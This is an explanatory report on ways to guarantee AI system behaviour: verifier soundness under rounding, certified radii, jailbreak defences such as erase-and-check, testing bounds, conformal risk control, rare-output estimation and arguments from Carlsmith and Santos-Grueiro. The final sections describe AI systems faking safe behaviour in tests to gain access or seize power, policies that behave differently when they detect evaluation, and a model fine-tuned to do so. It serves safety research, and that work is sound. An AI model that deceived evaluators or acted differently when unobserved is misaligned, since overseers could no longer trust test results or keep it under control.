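Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the operations used to run them. They used these networks to make every verifier they tested give wrong results. They distinguish theoretical soundness, where a verifier's bounds hold for the network's exact output, from practical soundness, where the bounds hold for the output that the deployed machine computes. They show that interval analysis and its variants provide only theoretical soundness, and argue that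 practical soundness needs much more computation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already found efficient ways to expose floating-point errors in two verifiers.

Rounding can also cause problems unintentionally. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found inputs that violated a property on one machine but satisfied it on another. For 2026 the organisers ran every claimed violation in one fixed software environment. They acknowledge that this makes the verdicts reproducible but does not give an answer that holds across machines for inputs very close to the limit.

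How much rounding matters depends on who made the network. If a company trained the network itself, rounding will mostly affect outputs near the threshold, and proving a slightly stricter property allows for this. If the weights come from a supplier the company doesn't trust, a proof in exact arithmetic is much less reassuring.

### Networks written to be provable

The preprint *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the rounding problem for an unusual kind of network. A language model is given a plain-language specification, such as the rule for checking card numbers, and writes a Python program that sets every weight of a small network without any training. The networks in the paper's collection have between 127 and about 195,000 weights.

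The researchers certified 12 of the 15 networks as exact on every input in a stated domain. One of the 12, which computes the day of the week, first had to be corrected because the model had written a constant as 4 instead of 5, which made every answer off by one day. A network for US income tax came within $1.90 of the right amount. The remaining two, which decode noisy signals and detect motion, have no single right answer for every input, so they were compared with the best possible statistical rule.

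The central theorem gives a condition under which a finite check is a proof. Suppose we express all the weights and inputs of a layer as whole-number multiples of suitable powers of two. If the absolute values of the terms each unit sums never total more than 2^24, float32 can represent every partial sum exactly, whatever the order of addition. Running the network once on each input then proves the result for every order. The rigged sum above fails the condition because its absolute values total more than twice 2^24.

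For the 8-bit calculator there were 327,680 inputs, and checking them all took 4.5 seconds. Larger domains needed a shortcut:

- The card-number network accepts 10^16 possible numbers. Reading a number digit by digit leads to only 145 distinct internal states, which a program checked in a tenth of a second.
- The routing network accepts 2^32 addresses, but its weights depend on only 20 bits of each address, so about a million patterns cover them all.
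- The gene finder reads DNA of any length. It can reach only three states, so checking 192 transitions covers every sequence.
- The maze network updates each cell from its neighbours. Checking 80 local configurations proves the rule for mazes of every size, up to a limit on the number of steps.

The Roman-numeral and tax networks use weights such as 0.01, which have no exact binary form, so the researchers bounded the total rounding error. For Roman numerals, this error is at most 0.0088, and it would have to reach 0.5 to change the answer.

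Bhattacharjee and colleagues also list what happens outside each domain, which verification papers rarely do.

| Network | Where the certificate holds | What happens outside | A cheap check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, routing, card numbers | Every correctly encoded input | No such inputs | Check the encoding |
| Tic-tac-toe (never loses) | Every legal position | No legal positions left | Check the encoding |
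| Day of the week | Real dates from 1600 to 2399 | Gives some weekday anyway | Validate the date |
| Roman numerals | Standard numerals from 1 to 3,999 | Gives a value by adding and subtracting letters | Check the spelling |
| Sudoku checker | Completely filled grids | Calls unfinished grids invalid | Count the filled cells |
| Income tax | Incomes up to 2 million dollars | Error grows, and filing status fails above about 3 million | Flag higher incomes |
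| Chess check detector | One piece per square, one white king, kings apart | May report a false check | Inspect the board |
| Hydrogen counter | Atoms with no more bonds than chemistry allows | Reports zero hydrogens for an overloaded atom | Add up the bonds |
| Shortest path | Edge lengths 1 to 5, enough rounds, distances up to 4,096 | Reports longer distances as 4,096 | Flag an answer of 4,096 |
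| Maze distance | Enough steps, at most about 1.39 million | Reports distant cells as the number of steps | Flag that answer |
| Gene finder | Letters A, C, G and T, in a fixed reading position | Treats unknown letters as outside a gene | Check the letters |

The network gives no warning of an error in any of these cases. The shortest-path network passed every test on graphs of up to 200 nodes, but on a path with edges of length 5 it first went wrong at step 820, where the distance is 4,100, as the proof had predicted. Changing the hardware settings can also take the network outside the certified domain. In a 16-bit format, which many systems use for speed, the same network is wrong from the first step.

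The researchers compared proof with testing by altering single weights in four of the networks. Of 567 alterations that broke exactness, tests on 20,000 random inputs missed 42, all of which the certificates caught. None of the misses were in the calculator, and 29 were in the routing network, where one faulty route may affect only a small part of the address space.

To test whether the method works beyond the original collection, fresh sessions of the same model family wrote networks for 30 new specifications. Certificates proved that 25 of the networks were exact on the first attempt. The other five computed tax and came within 11 cents of the correct amount at every whole dollar in one test run, but only one was proved to stay within a dollar for every order of addition. An open model with 27 billion parameters passed 23 of the 30, and 25 when it had more time and could run its code.

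The same architectures, when trained on examples, judged Sudoku grids perfectly in every test but never beat chance on card numbers, even after ten million examples. Networks trained on Roman numerals up to 999 got every larger numeral wrong. The paper proves that if an input is always zero in training, the network learns nothing about that input from more data in the same range.

The proofs take little computation because the weights are simple and the networks have few reachable states. Networks trained on data rarely have either feature, and the collection contains no transformer, the architecture behind language models. The researchers concede that an ordinary program is simpler for a rule that stands alone. They see more use for such networks as exact parts inside a larger learned model, but a proof about the whole model would still need to cover the learned parts. The certificate also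 shows only that a network matches its specification, so if the specification contained an outdated tax schedule, a network that followed it would pass just as easily.

### Guarantees around one input

Nobody can write down the set of all pictures of cats, so researchers usually prove a smaller claim about a trained image classifier. They show that its answer for one particular image stays the same under every change up to a certain size, called the certified radius.

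One way to find it uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L × d. Let the margin be the best class's score minus the runner-up's, and let L apply to this difference and to the best class's lead over every other class. The answer can't change within

radius = margin / L

A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. Dividing the margin between the output and a limit by L gives a radius within which no input can push the output past that limit. If the margin is 4 and L is 8, the radius is 0.5. It is hard to find an L that is both correct and small. In the network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), each term has a constant of 1, and adding them gives L = 2. At x = 0.2 the output is 0.6 below a limit of 0.8, so the certified radius is 0.3. The slope of y never exceeds 1, so L = 1 would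 also be correct and would double the radius. Even that radius is too cautious, because y never exceeds 0.5 and so no input reaches the limit. The problem is worse in deep networks, because the simplest bound multiplies the constants of the layers. Twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of about 3,300. Rounding also matters, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses certificates of this kind on real hardware.

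Randomised smoothing avoids the need to analyse the network's inside. The system adds random noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for every number in the input. Let p₁ be the probability of the most common answer and p₂ the probability of the next. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed answer stays the same for every change of length less than

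R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

This is because moving the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. In the worst case, the boundary between the two answers is a flat surface at right angles to the move. If an answer has probability 0.9, that boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the input, or 0.64 when σ is 0.5. Moving the input that far lowers the answer's probability to one half, and the other answer can then be equally likely.

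For an image of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.64 allows a change of 0.64 in a single number, or of about 3/255 in each of the numbers at once. More noise enlarges the radius if the probabilities stay the same, but it also makes the image harder to recognise, which lowers p₁.

The method works for networks of any size and needs no change to the weights, although developers usually train the classifier on noisy images so that it classifies them more accurately. The guarantee covers the smoothed system, not a single run of the original classifier. It is also partly statistical, because the system estimates p₁ from samples. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, we can say with 99.9 percent confidence that p₁ is at least 0.99993. That limits the guaranteed radius to about 3.8σ, however stable the classifier is.

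### Why text is different

A small change to every pixel usually leaves a picture looking the same to a person, so images within a small radius of the original should mostly get the same answer. Text has no equivalent radius, because changing one word can reverse the meaning, as when "do not refund this order" becomes "do now refund this order", while a faithful paraphrase may share no words with the original.

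Researchers can instead measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside a model. The sentence-classifier benchmark in the 2026 competition does this with questions to medical chatbots and questions asking whether a chatbot is human. To build it, researchers generate variants of a sentence by changing characters and words and by paraphrasing it with a language model. They convert the variants into embeddings of 30 numbers and find the smallest box that contains them. The verifier then tries to prove that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly.

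Such a proof covers infinitely many points, but most may not correspond to any sentence, and a paraphrase that the creators didn't generate may lie outside the box. The proof also starts from the embeddings, so it doesn't cover the much larger language model that computes them.

Certificates for prompts therefore tend to count edits. Kumar and colleagues introduced a method called erase-and-check in 2023, which works with any filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. To guard against added endings of up to d tokens, it does the following:

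1. Apply the filter to the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and apply the filter again, and repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

Suppose the filter recognises a harmful prompt P, and an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end to disguise it. One of the shortened versions is then exactly P, so the method rejects the disguised prompt whatever the added tokens are. The proof requires no assumptions about the language model or about how the attacker chose the tokens.

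The guarantee covers only harmful prompts that the filter already detects, with a limited number of added tokens. A harmful request reworded so that the filter misses it is not covered. The method can also guard against tokens inserted anywhere in the prompt, but this takes many more checks. It needs 21 checks for an added ending of up to 20 tokens, and 166,751 for up to three tokens inserted anywhere in a 100-token prompt. Each extra check also makes it more likely that a harmless prompt is rejected by mistake. If the filter wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless texts, and its errors were independent, 21 checks would reject 19 percent of harmless prompts. The true figure would probably be lower, because errors on such similar texts overlap.

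SmoothLLM, another method from 2023, applies smoothing to text. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and takes a majority vote over whether the answers comply with a harmful request. Its guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once enough of its characters have changed. That was plausible for the strings of gibberish that attackers used at the time, but an attack in ordinary, persuasive language may well still work with a few characters changed.

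The domain certificate of Emde and colleagues covers every prompt because the limit it sets depends only on the response. Their system accepts a response only if the main model gives it a probability not much higher than a small second model does. The second model does not receive the prompt, so no prompt can raise the limit. This test sometimes rejects good answers, and the certificate is useful only where the second model gives forbidden responses very low probabilities.

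### Can proof scale to advanced AI?

Dalrymple and colleagues, who ranked proofs near the top of their scale of evidence, want to extend them to much more capable systems. Their Guaranteed Safe AI programme has three components. A specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier then produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

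The first objection is that a language model with 8 billion parameters is about 100,000 times larger than the small vision transformers in the competition, which have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their creators also replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. Transformers are harder to verify per parameter, too, because their attention layers multiply activations by one another, so fixing which units are on no longer leaves a linear formula.

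In 2024, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. They found that understanding how a network works allowed shorter proofs, although small errors in that understanding added up and weakened the bounds. In 2026, a team behind the NeuralSAT verifier posted *ZonoGPT*, a preprint aimed at large GPT-type models. Wadhwa and colleagues already compute limits for full-sized language models, a more modest kind of proof that covers one prompt at a time.

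Supporters of the programme can reply that it doesn't require a proof about the network. An advanced AI could propose a plan or a program together with a proof that it is safe, and a small checker could accept or reject it. Proofs are hard to find but comparatively easy to check, and AI systems are getting better at finding them. Vibecheck's second place is some evidence that they can also speed up work on verification tools. This approach answers much of the objection about size, but it lets the AI act only where it can supply a proof.

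The objection to world models seems more serious to me. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof about an AI's effects on the physical world is a proof about a simplified description of that world, and that nobody will soon have descriptions accurate enough for the worst threats. A small example from the competition is the task of proving that a controller keeps a drone stable, where a second neural network, trained to approximate the drone's motion, stands in for the drone. The proof covers the real drone only if the approximation is close enough, and checking that requires measurements.

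Dalrymple and colleagues expect world models to include their own uncertainty, so that the result is a bound on risk. For a drone, engineers can measure the errors in the approximation and allow for them. For an AI that gives advice to millions of people, the world model would have to predict how people respond, and the specification would have to define harm. A proof is therefore most convincing where the relevant part of the world is small and well measured, or where the property concerns only what a computer does, as with the refund cap.

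## What does a clean test on sampled inputs guarantee?

Most operators of language models have no proof to rely on, so they test the system on a sample of inputs. If they draw the sample at random from the inputs the system will receive in use, a test with no failures supports a guarantee, though a weaker one than people tend to expect.

### Zero failures in n trials

Suppose the system fails with probability p on an input drawn from a distribution D. In n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 percent bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have a chance of only 5 percent:

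(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n.

After 10,000 clean trials, the failure rate could therefore still be 3 in 10,000, or up to 300,000 failures over a billion uses. The shop's 5,000 clean test conversations give a bound of 6 in 10,000. To support a claim of at most 1 in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 clean conversations. A claim of at most one in a billion would need about three billion.

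The 95 percent describes the method, not this particular system. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean run would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Increasing the confidence to 99.9 percent raises the bound only to about 6.9/n. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, use a general version of the bound that allows for some failures. With one failure in n trials, it gives about 4.7/n at 95 percent confidence.

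Testers can easily break the assumption of independent trials. If 10,000 conversations come from 100 customers, they contain much less information than 10,000 conversations from different people. Repeated attempts also make a clean result weaker evidence. Suppose a shop tests 20 bad system prompts, each on a fresh sample and each with only a 5 percent chance of a clean run. The chance that at least one passes is 64 percent.

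One answer per prompt is enough to estimate the average failure rate under D, but it is weak evidence about any single prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely token, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

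### Choosing a threshold with conformal risk control

Operators can use test data to measure a system as it stands, and also to decide how cautious it should be to meet an error limit they have chosen in advance. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a general method for the second use.

Suppose the shop has a program that gives each draft reply a suspicion score, and a person reviews every draft that scores above a cutoff. The shop wants to limit how often a misleading reply reaches a customer. It would proceed as follows:

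1. Set aside a calibration set of n conversations that played no part in building the model or the scoring program. People label which of the draft replies are misleading.
2. Define a loss between 0 and 1 for each conversation. Here it is 1 if a misleading reply would reach the customer and 0 otherwise. A stricter cutoff must never increase the loss.
3. Choose a limit α on the expected loss.
4. Pick the least strict cutoff for which (total loss on the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

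The expected loss on the next conversation is then at most α. With n = 999 and α = 0.01, the cutoff may let through at most nine misleading replies, because (9 + 1)/1,000 = 0.01. With α = 0.001, it may let through none. For any smaller α, no cutoff satisfies the rule, so the shop has to send every reply to a person. Very low error limits therefore need very large calibration sets, as with the 3/n bound.

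The proof assumes that the calibration conversations and the next one are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Someone who already knew the losses of all n + 1 conversations could choose the least strict cutoff that kept their average at or below α. The next conversation is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that cutoff is at most α. The shop doesn't know the next conversation's loss, so the rule adds 1, the largest possible loss, in its place. This makes the shop's cutoff at least as strict, and a stricter cutoff can't increase the loss. The argument works for any model and any scoring program, but a poor scoring program will send far more replies to people.

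Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on a network that marks polyps in images of the gut, with a limit of 10 percent on the expected share of polyp pixels it misses. They calibrated on 1,000 images, tested on another 781, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits of the data. The network missed 9.87 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so the measured rate presumably exceeded 10 percent in many of the splits. The theorem allows this because its expectation averages over the calibration data as well as the new case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit. An operator usually has only one calibration set, and the expected miss rate with that set may be above the limit.

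*Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (Overman, Vallon and Bayati, 2024) applies the method to trained models whose weights the user can't change. One example is a model that predicts how long cancer patients will survive. Its predictions should fall as the cancer stage rises, but they may not if the model was trained without that constraint. The procedure replaces each prediction with an interval around it and widens the intervals until a function with the desired property fits inside them, at least approximately.

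To decide how wide the intervals must be, Overman and colleagues use a property tester, a procedure that looks for violations at a few randomly chosen inputs. If some function with the property fits inside all the intervals, the tester always accepts. If every such function leaves the intervals on more than a share ε of the inputs, the tester rejects with probability at least ρ. Each rejection counts as a loss of 1, and conformal risk control keeps the expected loss at or below α. The expected loss is at least ρ times the probability that the intervals are still that far from the property, so

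probability of being far from the property ≤ α / ρ

With α = 0.01 and ρ = 0.2, this is 5 percent. Running the tester ten times for each loss raises ρ to 0.89, but then 1,000 calibration points provide only 100 losses.

This avoids retraining, but the model's original predictions still break the rule. A user who needs single numbers has to choose one from each interval so that together they follow the rule. The method is also better suited to models that predict numbers than to models that write text. Overman and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of network, that if the training labels are biased, more parameters or more training data won't make the model follow the rule, so a larger model may need the same adjustment.

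### Guarantees from abstaining

The shop's limit applied to misleading replies as a share of all conversations. Customers who get an answer may care more about the share of given answers that are wrong. A stricter cutoff can raise that share if it mostly removes correct answers, so the loss no longer falls steadily as the system becomes more cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their original method can then have an expected loss close to the maximum, whatever limit the operator chose.

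Lee and colleagues address this problem for question answering with a method called selective generation. The system answers if its confidence score is high enough and otherwise replies "I don't know". With a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, over the draw of the calibration set, the error rate among the answers given stays below a chosen limit. This avoids the weakness of a guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets, although up to 5 percent of calibration sets can still lead to an error rate above the limit.

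A question can have many correct answers in different words. If only exact matches with a reference answer counted as correct, many good answers would count as errors and the system would abstain far too often. Lee and colleagues therefore count an answer as correct if the reference answer follows from it. Human labels are expensive, so one version of their method also uses labels from a classifier and accounts for the classifier's errors in the guarantee. In tests that included GPT-3.5-Turbo, this version met the chosen limits while answering more questions than the comparison methods.

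The guarantee depends on allowing the system to abstain, and a system that never answers meets any limit on the error rate. If a system answers 2,000 of 10,000 customer questions with an error rate of 5 percent, 100 customers get a wrong answer and 8,000 get none. The errors may also be concentrated in one area. If a tenth of the answers concern warranties, half of those could be wrong and the overall error rate would still be 5 percent, provided all the other answers were right.

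*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the original method to cases like this. The limit holds up to a margin that depends on how much the cutoff moves when one example is left out of the calibration set. For a system that can abstain, Angelopoulos expects the margin to be small in practice, because most models' confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones reasonably well.

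### When the inputs change

All these guarantees assume that inputs in use come from the same source as the test inputs. If they don't, there has been a distribution shift, and how much of the guarantee survives depends on its size. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in the test and Q(x) its probability in use, and let v(x) again be the chance that the system fails on x. Suppose no input is more than B times as likely in use as in the test, so Q(x) ≤ B × P(x) for every x. Then

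failure rate in use = Σ Q(x) v(x) ≤ B × Σ P(x) v(x) = B × failure rate in the test

Suppose 1 percent of the shop's test messages were in Portuguese, and the share rises to 20 percent after the shop opens a branch in Lisbon. If the mix of messages within each language stays the same, B is 20, and the bound on the failure rate from 10,000 clean trials rises from 0.0003 to 0.006. The failure rate itself rises by the full factor of 20 only if all the failures involve Portuguese messages.

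If the test could never have drawn a Portuguese message, there is no finite B and therefore no bound. The assistant could fail on every Portuguese message without affecting the test results. Even when B is finite, the shop can't determine it from the test results. It could estimate B by monitoring messages after release, but only for the features it thinks to measure.

The condition is also stricter for text than it may look. Any message containing a new product name had zero probability in the old test, even though the name may make no difference to the assistant. In practice, engineers assume that failures depend on a few features, such as language and topic, and compare how common those features are in the test and in use. The guarantee is then no more reliable than that assumption.

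Angelopoulos and colleagues extend conformal risk control to some kinds of distribution shift, and *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends it to data that are not exchangeable. Such methods can give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new inputs, but this doesn't help if the calibration set could not have contained any such cases.

An adversary can make the shift as large as they like. Suppose a message that always triggers an excessive refund has a probability of one in a trillion in the test. An adversary who sends only that message makes B a trillion, and the bound becomes 0.0003 times a trillion, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. An adversary also learns from earlier answers, so successive attempts are neither independent nor exchangeable.

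Finding such a message may not take much ingenuity. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the models they were testing. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million. With the most effective rewording, it was 28 percent.

### Failures too rare to sample

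Some failures would be so serious that even one in a million is too many, but ordinary testing would need an impractical number of runs to measure such low rates. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this problem low-probability estimation. They studied transformers with one, two and four layers, and asked how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice. They tested 256 tokens for each of eight types of input, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. They found the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs, and limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

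Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose an output occurs on one input in a million, and the new distribution makes the inputs that cause it 10,000 times as likely. About 655 of the 65,536 samples will then produce the output. Each counts as 1/10,000 of an occurrence, which gives the correct estimate of one in a million. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find inputs that make the output more likely.

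The method fails if the search doesn't find those inputs. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. A search won't find an input that produces a particular hash, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

They therefore also tried to extrapolate from the model's activations. Their main method for this splits each recorded activation into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 recorded activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the output. This requires no example of the failure, but it assumes that the two parts are independent, which uncorrelated quantities may not be.

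Importance sampling gave the better estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. The comparison depends on how one scores errors, however. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton used the loss

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero would get an infinite penalty, so the researchers first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real application.

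Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero. For the rarest outputs, the importance sampling methods often found no triggering input and returned zero, while the activation-based method tended to overestimate. They propose another method that approaches the rare event in stages. For example, if each of six stages has a one in ten chance given the one before, the event has a one in a million chance. When they penalised errors in both directions about equally, the new method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied for best on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the activation-based method beat it because its estimates were too high. Overestimating is usually better than underestimating for a safety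 decision, but a method that tends to overestimate does not give a proven upper bound.

These methods could in principle help with distribution shift. Wu and Hilton suggest a test distribution that gives some probability, however small, to every input the model might meet, including those that would reveal a model that behaves well only when tested. If no input were more than a million times as likely in use as in this distribution, a failure probability of one in a billion under the test distribution would mean a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 in use. But the estimate would have to be reliable for probabilities as small as one in a billion, and the experiments so far cover only single tokens from very small models.

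Angell and colleagues work with larger models, but estimate the chance of a harmful answer to one given prompt. They use steering to make an unsafe version of the model, sample answers from it, and reweight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and overall they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. The steered model must be able to produce every answer the original can, so they mix the original model back in. The sample can still miss kinds of harmful answer that steering doesn't make more common. The method also needs access to the weights and a judge that recognises harm.

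In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use many evaluation queries to forecast the worst query in a much larger set. For each evaluation query, they measure the probability p that it elicits the unwanted behaviour and convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher ones.

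In practice, −ln p for the worst query should shrink by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose it is 16 for the worst of 100 queries and 12 for the worst of 1,000, a drop of a quarter. The forecast is then 9 for 10,000 queries and 6.75 for 100,000. These four values correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 9 million, 1 in 160,000, 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 850. A developer could therefore forecast a serious risk even if every answer in the evaluation had been harmless.

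They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of evaluation size, deployment size and model, 72 percent were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the line.

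Most of these experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer takes many samples. Angell and colleagues used steered models to estimate the chance of any harmful answer. They forecast the worst-case risk well on new rewordings of harmful requests, but the set they predicted was only a little over twice as large as the one they started from.

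Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that adversaries don't adapt to the model. They also assume that the line stays straight beyond the data. A type of query that makes up one in a million deployment queries would almost certainly be absent from 900 evaluation queries. If the model handles that type unusually badly, the forecast will be too low.

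## What can be said about inputs that cannot be tested in advance?

The forecasts of Jones and colleagues extend to queries that nobody has sent yet, as long as they resemble those in the evaluation. For some inputs, though, a realistic test would be dangerous. Suppose the shop wanted to know how its refund assistant would behave with unrestricted control of the company's bank account. The shop would have to grant that access to find out, and if the assistant emptied the account, the shop might go out of business before it could fix the problem.

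In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls an input dangerous if it gives an advanced AI system a genuine option to escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Developers can train and test only on safe inputs, so they have to infer how the system will behave on the dangerous ones. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes", because nobody can correct the system and try again after a catastrophe.

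People judge all the time how someone would act in a situation that has never come up. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* also points out that the system only has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually receives. This is a smaller task than guaranteeing safety on every input, but developers can't list in advance which dangerous inputs the system will receive.

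### From safe inputs to dangerous ones

Carlsmith breaks the problem into four steps, which can serve as the premises of an argument:

1. The system follows its instructions on safe inputs, and the testers judge this correctly.
2. It isn't faking this behaviour to mislead them about what it will do later.
3. Nothing else that is new about dangerous inputs stops it from following instructions.
4. The instructions rule out catastrophic behaviour.

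If all four hold, the system behaves safely on dangerous inputs. If each were 90 percent likely given the ones before it, there would be a 66 percent chance that all four hold. The system might still behave safely when one of them fails.

Testers can easily judge whether an assistant obeyed a refund cap, but they may be unable to judge a long piece of research by a system that knows more than they do. Carlsmith suggests that weaker AI systems they already trust could help, but he doubts that this works across a large gap in ability. Fewer inputs are safe as systems improve, since a system that is good enough at hacking is dangerous on any ordinary network. He thinks some errors at this stage are survivable, because a system that learned to cheat on tasks won't necessarily try to seize power.

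Carlsmith worries most about faking, where a system behaves well only to gain access. Such a system gives the same answers in tests as an honest one, so good answers don't help testers tell the two apart. Testers could try a fake opportunity to misbehave, such as a simulated bank account that looks real. This would solve much of the problem if the system could never tell the difference, but a system more capable than its testers may well spot the simulation. If developers detect faking and train the system until their detector stops reacting, they may get a system that hides it better. Carlsmith thinks this is less likely if they keep the detector out of training and use it only to check the result.

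To show when novelty is harmless, Carlsmith imagines an AI that must never press a button for extra computing power, and whose developers can't test it with fans of the Miami Dolphins. They can leave fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of training, then check that the AI still doesn't press the button with them. If it doesn't, and it isn't faking, there is little reason to expect trouble with Dolphins fans, because the switch to them closely resembles the switches already tested. An AI's first real chance to take power may not resemble anything in its tests. Carlsmith therefore advises developers to avoid increasing a system's abilities when they first expose it to dangerous inputs.

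He considers the last premise the easiest to secure, since sabotage or an attempted takeover would plainly violate almost any sensible instruction.

### Two assistants that pass the same tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, a preprint, puts the difficulty about faking into a theorem. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action, based on the conversation so far and on any signal that differs between tests and real use. The theorem makes three assumptions:

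- The testers see only behaviour, and only in a finite set of conversations.
- Policies can depend on the signal.
- At least two possible policies behave identically in every tested conversation and differently in some others.

Under these assumptions, no such test can tell the two policies apart. Each action in a tested conversation has the same probability under both policies, so each possible test record does too, and no way of scoring the records can favour one policy over the other. Passing the test identifies only a class of policies that the test cannot distinguish. Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability.

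Two such policies are easy to construct for the shop. Suppose all its test orders have numbers beginning with 9 and no real order does. Assistant A never refunds more than 100 dollars. Assistant B does the same when the order number begins with 9, and otherwise refunds whatever the customer asks for. The two give identical results in 5,000 test conversations, and they would still do so if the shop ran five million.

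The theorem depends mostly on the third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. Any finite test leaves some conversations out, so the theorem would hold even for models that can't recognise a test. Recognition matters because a model that can recognise tests could pass them and still fail often in use. A random sample of real conversations would have given an upper bound on how often B overpays, but the shop's test orders give none. Copying real orders into the tests would expose B, but another policy might rely on a different clue, such as a payment tool that responds suspiciously fast.

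Santos-Grueiro illustrates the gap with a simulated agent that crosses a grid containing lava. In the tests, blue guardrails always mark the safe bridge. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees too few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs, the first agent failed 0.009 percent of the time and the second 0.008 percent. When the guardrails were missing in half the layouts, the first failed 0.024 percent of the time and the second 48 percent.

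Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output one label when its system prompt announced an evaluation and another when it announced deployment. After about 1,500 examples, it chose correctly on every new request in his test. When the system prompts were reworded, it gave the intended label in only 15.9 percent of 2,880 cases and neither label in two-thirds. He takes the experiment as evidence that a preference for simple solutions in training won't reliably exclude policies that behave differently under evaluation and deployment. It shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce such a policy deliberately, but not how often one arises unintentionally.

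A further result in the paper is more useful to testers. Suppose a conversation is equally likely to be a test or real use, and let I be the mutual information, measured in natural units, between everything the model observes and which of the two it is in. This is a measure of how much the observations reveal. Then for any outcome,

difference in probability between tests and use ≤ √(2I)

If the observations amount to a single clue that is right 60 percent of the time, I is about 0.02 and the difference is at most 20 percentage points. For the difference to stay below 1 in 10,000, the clue could be right at most 50.005 percent of the time. With tests that realistic, the shop's 5,000 clean conversations would support a limit of 7 in 10,000 for real use, compared with 6 in 10,000 for the tests.

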